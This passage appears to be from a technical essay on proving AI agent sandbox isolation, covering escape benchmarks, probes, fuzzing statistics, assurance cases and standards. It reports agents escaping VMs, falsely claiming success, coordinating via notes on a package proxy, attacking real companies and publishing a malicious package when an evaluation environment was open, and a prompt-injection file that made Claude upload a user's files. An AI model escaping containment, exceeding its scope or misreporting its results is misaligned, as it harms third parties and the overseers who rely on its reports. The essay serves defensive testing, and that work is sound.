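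Some of these runs ended with the model claiming that the task was impossible. In others, the model refused to continue without explicit authorisation. Refusal phrases appeared in about 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs, although models often carried on after a refusal and sometimes succeeded. Marchand and colleagues think that refusals explain a large share of the affected GPT models' failures.

If Ana's engineers used such a model as their attacker, many clean runs would reflect its training to refuse rather than the strength of the sandbox. A real attacker's model might not refuse. Before they count a run as clean, they should check how many commands the agent issued, how much of the budget it used and which routes it tried. A run without a serious attempt is indeterminate. Engineers can test whether the agent is able and willing to escape by giving it a sandbox with a seeded fault.

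An agent's own report isn't enough to show an escape either. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, and it falsely claimed success in 86.7 per cent of the failures examined. The exact-match rule prevented these claims from counting as escapes.

### Crashes that hide an escape

With a budget of 100 million tokens, the agents started to crash their sandboxes. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crashed sandbox, as did 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The crashes typically happened early and left the agent unable to do anything more. Success on the harder tasks seemed to level off at large budgets, but because the crashes had ended so many runs, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had reached their limit.

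The benchmark counts a crash as a failure to escape. Marchand and colleagues argue that in practice a crash would attract attention and end the attack. That may be true of a closely watched system, but many services restart a crashed sandbox automatically, which lets the attacker try again. On one level 4 task, Mythos Preview escaped once and crashed the sandbox in the other four runs. With only those four runs, the benchmark would have recorded no escapes, even though the agent could escape the sandbox.

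In 18 of the failed runs, the agent crashed the virtual machine around its container. These crashes were arguably escapes, because the agent had affected something outside its sandbox. At Ana's firm, an agent that freezes the server breaks claim C, which covers the timing of Ben's calendar requests, even if it never reads a file. Ana's engineers should record a crash outside the sandbox as a failed availability test. If only the sandbox crashes, they should restart it and let the agent continue.

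### Tests of stronger sandboxes

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. The next step is to run the same tasks against gVisor, microVMs and carefully hardened containers, but no independent group appears to have published such a comparison. There is little research on the subject. Rashidi's survey put only six of its 39 papers under escape and adversarial benchmarks.

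The vendor Edera assessed its own product, which gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel, against the 18 scenarios. Its *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16, mitigated one and left one open. In the open one, the operator had attached the host's whole file system to the sandbox. Edera ran 14 scenarios on a live system and judged the other four from the design. Some attacks failed because Edera's kernel was newer than the flaw, and an up-to-date container host would have blocked them too. The comparison with deliberately weakened containers therefore makes the product's advantage look larger than it is.

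Edera also gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside the sandbox, the product's documentation and several days to find a way out, but the model didn't escape. This harder test is better evidence, but Edera doesn't report the number of attempts or the token budget. The test also used only one model, which scored well below Mythos Preview on the benchmark.

Dinaburg, who works for the security firm Trail of Bits, tried a more capable attacker. As Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had to escape from an ordinary virtual machine in which nobody had planted a flaw. Dinaburg counts three escapes, one at each stage of updating the host:

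- With the original software, the agent used a recently disclosed kernel flaw. The host froze before the agent could read the flag, so this was really a crash.
- With the distribution's latest updates, it escaped through known flaws that those updates didn't fix.
- With key components rebuilt from the newest source code, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a reliable escape. It worked for about 12 hours at a time.

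The set-up favoured the agent in two ways. Dinaburg had turned off the host's protections against processor flaws, and the agent started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it. This left room for cheating, which Dinaburg considered acceptable because a person could check the final exploit. The results still suggest that each update made the escape harder but not impossible. Dinaburg concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exposed parts to contain such an agent, and that even a display adds to them. Schneier (2026) quotes this conclusion with approval in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. According to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, provided some containment in these tests, although vulnerabilities remained.

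Vercel's Firecracker-based sandbox shows how a test's result can change with the attacker. Before the company opened its public challenge, its chief technology officer had an open-weight model try to break out of the sandbox, and the model made a serious attempt. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, it mapped the kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it didn't escape.

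A researcher at the security firm pwn.ai then entered the challenge, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning model and people directing the work. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researcher found a critical flaw in the host kernel's networking code. On Vercel's production service, a sandbox could use the flaw to read the host's memory, about 32 bytes with each packet it sent. On laboratory machines set up to match Vercel's, the researcher also crashed a host and took control of one. According to Vercel, no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's data, and there is no sign of a real attack. The flaw was very probably already there when the open-weight model failed to find it.

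Even a public challenge gives limited evidence if nobody wins. Vercel paid only for findings that showed the boundary breaking, not for those based on reading code alone. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for false alarms, but a researcher who finds suspicious code and can't exploit it before the deadline has little reason to report it.

### What no escapes in n runs can rule out

Suppose Ana's engineers have made n serious attempts with one agent and none has escaped. If each run has the same chance p of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean result very unlikely. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

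p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an escape | 95% upper limit on the escape rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent makes no escapes in n runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its escape rate is approximately 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. Five runs without an escape are compatible with a sandbox that the agent escapes nearly half the time. Marchand and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives an upper limit of 43 per cent for a task with no escapes in five runs.

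An upper limit of 1 per cent on the escape rate may still be too high if an attacker gets many attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting out at least once. In general, a clean test of n runs can't rule out an escape rate at which an attacker with n attempts would almost certainly succeed.

To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of success, the engineers therefore need about 58 clean runs for every attempt the attacker can make. If the supplier in claim B sends one invoice a month, covering a year of invoices takes about 700 clean runs. Ana's firm could afford that at a dollar a run. An agent that makes thousands of attempts overnight would require far more runs than the firm could pay for, so the engineers would do better to limit the number of attempts or raise an alarm after the first few.

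### When the attacker chooses the input

These calculations assume that the attacker's attempts and the test runs are drawn at random from the same collection, but real attackers choose what to send.

For example, suppose the host reads a number between zero and about 4.3 billion from each of the invoice plugin's replies, and exactly one value makes the host hand over Ben's invoices. The engineers send ten million random values without a failure, though the test had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding that value. The formula gives an upper limit of about one failure in 3.3 million random replies. That limit is correct, since the true rate is about one in 4.3 billion. But a plugin author who has read the host's code and noticed the mistake sends that value first and succeeds every time, however rarely random replies cause a failure.

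The supplier with 12 invoices a year could avoid the limit in a similar way. If it can install the same host and plugin on its own computer, it can make all its failed attempts there and send Ana's firm only the PDF that works. The number of attempts the firm sees may therefore have little to do with the number the attacker has made.

The engineers' own runs may also be less independent than they seem. If a model doesn't know a certain technique, it may miss the same weakness in all 300 runs. On one level 3 task in SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each failed all five attempts, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, with larger budgets, each succeeded in all five. More runs with the older models at the original budget would have lowered the upper limit for those models but given no information about the newer ones. It is probably better to divide a fixed number of runs among several models,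 prompts and starting hints, and to report an upper limit for each combination. The engineers can then say that a particular model, with a particular budget and particular information, escaped in at most 6 per cent of runs, but they can't extend that limit to attackers in general.

### Watching behaviour and probing a property

Besides watching what an agent does, the engineers can test the property that would make an escape possible, which often takes much less effort.

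A review of 141,006 past evaluation runs at Anthropic found six, from three incidents, in which Claude models had reached the public internet. InfoQ (2026) attributes this to mistakes in how the test environments routed outgoing traffic. Suppose a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the runs at random. The chance that none of the six was among them is about

(1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.96

The reviewer would have missed the problem about 96 per cent of the time. The reviewer would have needed to check around 55,000 runs, nearly two-fifths of the total, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six with internet access, and would then have had to recognise that access in the record.

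In an affected environment, a single connection probe would have revealed the open route in seconds, whether or not an agent ever used it. The review of behaviour could count only runs in which the agent found the route and used it. There may well have been other runs in which the route was open but the agent never tried to connect, and the review would have missed them.

A probe tests only the environment it runs in, however. Repeating it in a correctly configured environment wouldn't reveal a fault in another, so engineers should run a probe in every environment before each batch of work. A probe also tests only a property that somebody has thought of. Few people would have written a test for agents leaving each other notes on a package proxy before OpenAI's agents did it, but somebody reading the agents' records could have noticed the notes without a test. It makes sense to probe for every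 known kind of opening and use samples of behaviour to look for unknown ones.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has left to find

The record of a fuzzing campaign also provides evidence, because it shows how often the fuzzer was still discovering something new when it stopped. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes quantifying this with methods that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a biologist has caught many species only once, there are probably more to find, but new ones are likely to be rare if every species has turned up dozens of times.

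In fuzzing, a "species" can be the path that an input takes through the program's code. Let n be the number of inputs so far and f₁ the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then roughly

f₁ / n

This is the Good–Turing estimate. It works because any one of the n inputs, if it had come last, would have shown something new only if no other input had taken the same path, and this is true of f₁ of them.

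Suppose the engineers send the host a million malformed plugin replies, and 40 paths occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input finds a new path is 40 in a million, or one in 25,000. At a thousand inputs per second, the fuzzer is still finding a new path about every 25 seconds, so it's too early to stop. After 100 million inputs, perhaps only ten paths have occurred once, and the estimate is one in ten million.

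The chance that the next input causes the first escape is no higher than the chance that it shows any new behaviour, because a first escape would be new behaviour. This holds as long as the engineers record behaviour in enough detail to tell an escape apart from what they have already seen.

The simple estimate assumes that the inputs are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. Many modern fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by keeping each input that reaches new code and producing variations of it, so the chance of hitting a particular fault rises during the campaign. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the simple estimate then substantially understates the risk, and they developed other estimates that correct for this. An engineer who relies on the simple estimate may stop a campaign that should have run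 many times longer.

The estimate also depends on how much detail the engineers record. Two replies can take the same path through the code even though only one does damage, for instance because it contains a larger number. If the engineers record only paths, the harmful reply won't count as new, and the estimate is no longer an upper limit on the risk.

Even a good estimate applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer. It doesn't cover a host call that the fuzzer never makes, or a reply from a plugin author who has studied the code. Once the estimate is very low, another billion inputs will probably add little. Since a determined attacker would look at the code that receives the replies, and there are only four host calls, the engineers could spend that time reading it instead.

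## Whether the sandbox tested is the sandbox in use

Ana's firm tested version 2.3 of the invoice plugin on version 5.1 of the host, with only the current user's folder attached. Those results apply to today's sessions only if today's sandbox matches that description or differs only in ways that don't matter, which is the fifth premise. A later change can make this premise false. It can also be false from the start if nobody checked that the sandbox was set up as described, as Anthropic discovered in one case in 2026.

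### A closed environment that was open

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases where models had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs in total.

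The evaluation company Irregular had built the environments. In each task, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden string. The prompts stated that everything was a simulation and that the model had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the string. But the machines were connected to the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

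In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, getting into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

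Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Neither company had noticed the open connection before then, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The corrected total is four incidents in seven runs. Environments from the same partner had been open, at least some of the time, for about six months before anyone noticed.

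Anthropic wrote that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection, so a single attempt to reach a listener would have revealed it. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, so a probe of the starting container's connection might have missed that route. The testers would have had to probe from every machine in the exercise and with every account the model could obtain there.

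Anthropic found that Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. But when researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to other copies of the model, they judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would also have missed this incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A connection probe doesn't depend on a model's judgement, because it tests directly whether a canary reaches the listener.

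### Which results lapse after a change

A change rarely makes every earlier result worthless. If the engineers note beside each result which parts of the system it depended on, they can see which results lapse when one of those parts changes. For Ana's firm, the list might look like this:

| Change | Results that lapse | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attaches the shared drive to the sandbox | File and credential probes; two-run comparisons for claim A | The same tests, with canaries on the drive |
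| A new version of the plugin | The review of its code; the list of programs that read its output | A review of the changes; a check for parts that run outside the sandbox; the matched runs for claims E and F if tool descriptions or arguments have changed |
| A new version of the host, or a new host call | The authorisation matrix, call sequences, malformed replies and both mediation runs | All of these, with nine more cells for each new call |
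| A kernel update | Agents' escape attempts; comparisons that involve shared kernel data; timings for claim C | A short set of probes at once, then the longer tests on a copy of the server |
| A new permitted address | Network results for claim D; the graph of the plugin's indirect reach | Connection and name-lookup probes; a test with a hostile stand-in at the new address |
| A more capable model | Agents' escape rates; the matched runs for claims E and F if the assistant uses the model | Escape attempts and matched runs with the new model |

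The results of the file and network probes still hold after a plugin update that changes only code inside the sandbox. A host update requires more retesting because the host's code enforces most of the sandbox's restrictions.

Firms have an incentive to delay kernel security patches, because installing one invalidates their test results. But a clean result gives little assurance if the kernel has a published flaw that attackers can read about. The engineers should install the patch, run the short set of tests, and finish the longer tests over the following days.

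Test results obtained with a model can become outdated even if nothing at the firm has changed. When a stronger model becomes publicly available, the plugin's author can use it, and the escape rate measured with last year's agent no longer reflects what a likely attacker can do. A model may also have learned about a particular environment during training. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the second message board on its package proxy had been trained while the first board existed. The engineers should therefore test with the model that will run in the sandbox, because a similar one may not have learned the same tricks.

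The table is useful only for changes that somebody reports. The billing company may replace its software without telling anyone, a model's provider may update it under the same name, and an administrator may change a firewall rule for an unrelated reason. Even a company that is strengthening its sandboxes can get a setting wrong. On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, another of OpenAI's internal models got limited internet access. *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes this to a misconfigured name server. OpenAI's monitoring detected the access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

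### Checks before and during use

Ana's engineers start by recording the exact configuration they tested. They read it from the running sandbox, because a settings file may show only the intended settings. The record includes the versions of the plugin, host, kernel and sandbox software, the attached folders, the permitted addresses, the name server, the resource limits, the model and its standing instructions. For programs and files, they store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do. Before each session, the host compares the new sandbox with the record and doesn't start the session if anything differs. This catches changes that nobody thought important, but it can't detect a change on a machine that the host doesn't examine, such as the office firewall.

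The host then runs a short set of probes that try to read a canary file in a test user's folder, connect to the engineers' listener, look up a name that contains a canary, find a planted key, and get the test user's invoice through a host call. All five attempts should fail, but a payment check on one of Ana's own invoices should succeed.

The engineers can't open the real sandbox as a positive control before every session, so a trusted program outside it sends a fresh canary to the listener and the name server each time to show that both are recording. Once a day, the engineers also run the probes in a copy of the sandbox with the routes opened on purpose.

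If the host attaches Ana's folder after the probes have finished, the probes have tested a different sandbox from the one she uses, which is another time-of-check gap. The probes should run once the sandbox is fully set up, just before the plugin's code starts, and should leave nothing behind. They should also run in Ana's own sandbox, since a special test account may have different settings.

A check at the start can't detect a fault that appears later in the session, which matters for long tasks. Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The engineers therefore keep two invented users in the production system and run the probes from those users' sessions every hour. Slower tests, such as the one that follows a spreadsheet through the converter, run every night. If a fault affects the invented users' sessions and the hourly probes can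 detect it, the engineers learn of it within about an hour. They also know to investigate only the sessions active since the last clean run, because the fault must have appeared after it.

When a probe fails, the host starts no new sessions, suspends the current ones and withdraws the plugin's keys. If a result is indeterminate, the engineers repeat the probe once and treat a result that is still indeterminate as a failure. Before restarting, they repeat the failed probe and test other routes through the same component, because closing one route may leave another open, as OpenAI learned from its rebuilt proxy.

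The mechanism that stops the work also needs testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed in the September escape. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. Ana's engineers can test their own stop mechanism by opening the route to the listener in a test user's session and timing how long the host takes to end the session.

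### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model's own API, and the keys should be kept outside the sandbox. The organisation should verify this setup before every evaluation.

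Anthropic recommends that, before an evaluation starts, the model being evaluated look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox. The test should be long, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs and each one gives the model another chance to escape.

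Partners should also confirm that each task is solvable. Both Opus 4.7 and the research model looked for targets on the internet after failing to reach the fictional ones. A solvability check would probably have removed part of the reason to look, although the internet connection would still have been open.

Prompts should now instruct the model not to access the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. This instruction is sensible, but it can't replace the sandbox. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Anthropic therefore also asks for a live monitor that alerts a person and ends any run that goes out of scope.

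OpenAI has similar plans. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes automated probers that regularly check whether controls work, tools that use OpenAI's models to test research environments, and a move towards continuous attacks by agents. Some of this work was still in development when the report came out.

Using automated monitors on transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic has since found no case in which a model broke through the company's sandbox, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox, though they show that set-up mistakes weren't limited to one partner. In October, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut live web access for internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around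 restrictions on websites.

The same month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described attacks by the company's strongest models on its strengthened containment. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. A fixed set of probes could detect many misconfigurations but would be very unlikely to reveal a new way out of a virtual machine.

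There is still little independent evidence. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. Neither company seems to have published how often environments fail its routine checks, so outsiders can't judge how many open environments the checks have caught.

### Risk, cost and false confidence

Although the probes in the short set are hostile code, they are mostly harmless in production even when they succeed, because they can read only invented data and contact only the engineers' own listener. They need no rights beyond the plugin's. Tests that use up memory, change files or let an agent attack the sandbox should be run on a copy of the production system. Because the copy may differ from the original, the engineers compare its recorded configuration with the production system's before they rely on the result.

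If the firm has 200 sessions a day and the set of checks takes three seconds, the checks use only ten minutes of machine time a day. False alarms are probably a bigger burden. With six checks per session, the host makes 1,200 checks a day, so if each one fails wrongly once in 10,000 times, a false alarm will stop work about every eight days. Automatically repeating a failed check once would remove most of these alarms if their causes are brief, such as a lost network packet. But if a canary has reached the listener, the check still counts as failed, even if the repeat passes.

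People who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Ana's firm could require a written cause for every dismissal and treat any failure without a known cause as real.

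The worry about false confidence is harder to answer. After a few hundred clean results, people may start to read "all six checks passed" as "the sandbox is secure", and postpone the longer tests. Passing the short set shows only that the checks found no change on the routes they cover. They can't detect a route that the original tests missed, so they will still pass after an attacker finds one.

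The engineers can reduce this risk by giving the full test an expiry date and showing it beside the daily result, for example "six checks passed; full test valid until 1 March". The host should refuse new sessions after that date, as it does when a probe fails. Three months seems a reasonable limit for a sandbox that runs capable agents, given how quickly newer models overtook older ones on SandboxEscapeBench. A simple plugin that runs fixed code on one user's data could probably go longer between full tests.

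## What a case for effective isolation must contain

Ana's engineers now have probe logs, a completed authorisation matrix, records of agents' escape attempts and a dated description of the sandbox. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies running the plugin next to Ben's invoices. The reasoning for that decision belongs in an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states what would defeat it.

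When the claim is about safety, engineers call the case a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a case has four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. Clean test results supply only the evidence, so a case for isolation also needs the other three parts.

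### The case for the invoice plugin

For confidentiality, the engineers can use claim A as the top claim: the invoice plugin in Ana's session can't obtain the contents, names or number of Ben's invoices, even if the plugin's author also has code in Ben's session. The claim covers the configuration they recorded and excludes processor timing. The five premises become sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
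|---|---|---|
| The claim is the one that matters | Ben's own list of what must stay private, compared with the claim | Ben also needs to hide something the claim omits, such as when he is working |
| The tests would have shown an escape | Positive controls before and after each run; a score on seeded faults | A control fails, or the suite misses a newly seeded fault |
| The tests covered every route | The inventory of host calls; all 45 cells of the matrix, now that there are five calls; both mediation runs; the graph of programs that read the plugin's output | A canary turns up in a program that isn't on the graph |
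| The tests tried as hard as the plugin's author would | Long runs by recent models with the host's source code; a skilled person's attack on the host calls | A stronger model escapes, or someone publishes a flaw in the microVM software |
| The sandbox tested is the one in use | The configuration record and the checks before each session | The host finds a difference, or the full test has expired |

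The scope also has to state where the plugin's code runs. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for office work, uses a virtual machine to run the code Claude writes. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, local MCP servers used to run there too, but the company moved them out because they were hard to audit there and some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. So evidence about Cowork's virtual machine doesn't cover a local plugin.

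The findings in the last column have different effects. If an agent reads one of Ben's invoices, the top claim is false, but if a positive control fails, the invoices may still be safe and the engineers have only lost their reason for thinking so. A team with a deadline can easily ignore a failed control, because nothing has leaked.

Doubts about the sub-claims also add up, since the argument needs all five. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Without that assumption, it could be from 50 to 90 per cent. If they are 99 per cent sure of four sub-claims but only 60 per cent sure that they tried as hard as the attacker would, the chance that all five hold can't exceed 60 per cent. These figures measure how well the argument is supported, and the sandbox may be sound even if the tests were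 poor.

One objection to assurance cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Ana's firm should give its case to somebody who gains nothing from its approval and ask them to try to refute it, starting with the last column of the table.

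### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration inspection | Which folders, addresses and rights the sandbox has, including ones that no probe tried | Whether the software enforces the settings |
| Probes | That this sandbox blocks a particular action today | Anything about an action that nobody tried |
| Interface assessment | Whether each permitted call gives the right answer to the right caller | What other programs later do with the result |
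| Attack by skilled people or models | That an escape exists, sometimes by a route nobody had listed | That a better attacker would also fail |
| Formal proof | That a stated property holds for every input the proof covers | Whether it is the right property, and whether the real machine matches the assumptions |
| Record of use | That ordinary work rarely causes visible trouble | Leaks that nobody would notice |

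For claim A, the strongest of these would be a proof about the code that answers host calls, followed by an interface assessment by someone who has also read that code, then a serious attack, then probes. Configuration inspection is weaker than probing because a setting may have no effect, and a record of use is weakest. The order depends on the question, though. One probe is better than any proof for finding out whether a sandbox has an open internet connection, because a proof would depend on an assumed configuration, which the probe can check.

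A record of use without reported leaks is weak evidence of isolation because leaks are hard to notice. The firm has 200 sessions a day, or 18,000 in 90 days. If nobody has reported a leak and people would notice every one, the upper limit on the leak rate is about one session in 6,000. If people would notice only one leak in ten, the limit rises to one in 600. If they would notice none, the record sets no limit. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned reply has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

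The firm must also decide which parts of the system need the most evidence. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that blocks selected system calls) have been dependable in its products, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed. In one attack that an outside researcher disclosed, a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's own API. It now passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

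Many companies run the same microVM software as Ana's firm, and many researchers attack it, but nobody else has tested the firm's five host calls. If the engineers have one more week, they should probably spend it on the calls.

### What a proof adds

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. In the earlier example, one value out of 4.3 billion made the host hand over Ben's invoices. A proof that the host never does this would have to cover every input that meets its assumptions, so nobody could complete it until that case was fixed.

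The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel with only the most essential functions). Its developers, Klein and colleagues, proved that 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. During the work, they found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which testing had also found.

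Murray and colleagues (2013) later proved a property of seL4 close to the two-run formula. If an operator configures the kernel to keep two programs apart, neither can learn about the other through the kernel, except where the policy allows it. The proof leaves out timing and assumes the hardware behaves as modeled. It also covers only the kernel. If Ana's firm ran its host on seL4, the host's code could still send Ben's invoice to Ana's plugin over a permitted connection, and the kernel would correctly deliver it.

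AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a library, and to inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

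The firm would want this kind of assurance against the supplier in claim B, who might send a PDF that exploits a bug in the plugin's PDF reader. If the reader were one of the 123 libraries, the proof would rule out memory errors at the entry points it covers. But the proof assumes a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, and the firm's server probably has a different kind of processor. The plugin may also use functions that the fuzzer's entry points never reach. And "exits normally" is a weak property, because a program could copy Ben's invoices into Ana's report and still exit normally.

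Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense when producing a proof, because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof. But the checker can't check whether the theorem is the one the firm needs, so people still have to read the statement and its assumptions. For the host calls, a useful theorem would be that the host returns only data belonging to the session's user, whatever the session requests. Proving this would make most of the "out of scope" tests unnecessary, but the engineers would still have to test the microVM, the PDF converter and the current settings.

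### What the standards require

A firm can comply with a security standard and still have little evidence of isolation, because many requirements can be met with a description even when a demonstration is possible.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out three methods in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A, 2022). Assessors can examine documents and mechanisms, interview people, or test by running something and comparing the result with what they expected. The control closest to sandboxing is SC-39, process isolation, which requires a separate execution domain for each running process. Assessors can choose whether to examine design documents, interview the developers or test the mechanism, so an organisation can pass without anyone running a hostile probe. Even a test wouldn't settle claim A, because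 two ordinary processes on one machine have separate execution domains, yet one could still learn the name of Ben's customer from an error message.

NIST has a more demanding control for such leaks, SC-31. It requires organisations to analyse covert channels and estimate their capacity, and an optional enhancement requires them to test some of the channels to see which are exploitable. But none of NIST's standard baselines includes SC-31, so most organisations never have to meet it.

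The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, require a demonstration that the product resists attack. Their vulnerability analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and at every level the evaluators must attack the product themselves. At the first level they try weaknesses from public sources. From the second they also analyse the product's design, and from the third its source code. They do accept the developer's description of the product's surroundings. If the developer's documents assume a competent administrator or a protected network, the evaluators don't check whether the customer has one.

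The levels differ in how strong an attacker the product must resist. Evaluators measure this by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. For example, an attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4 points) scores 10 if it needs nothing else special. A product with that flaw can still pass the first two levels, which cover only attacks that score less than 10. If an AI model lets a beginner carry out the same attack in a day, the score drops to zero and the product fails at every level, although its code is the same. Evaluators could count the model as special equipment, but that is hard to justify once anyone can rent it.

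OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard addresses the subject more directly. Its 2025 drafts call for each tool or plugin to run in an isolated sandbox, with only the file, network and system-call access it needs and with enforced resource limits. OWASP words these requirements as things to verify, which suggests that isolation should be demonstrated. But they don't specify probes, positive controls or an attacker's budget, so a lenient assessor could accept a printout of the container's settings as evidence.

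OpenAI wants to require a full safety argument for its own models. It tightened isolation in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a finding that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

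In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), under the policy training runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, a finding that would defeat a case for effective isolation. On-call staff no longer make that decision. In June, they had let a run continue despite signs of a leak.

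### Whether a sandbox can be enough

A well-built case could still fail if capable agents can get out of any sandbox that leaves them useful, and specialists disagree about this.

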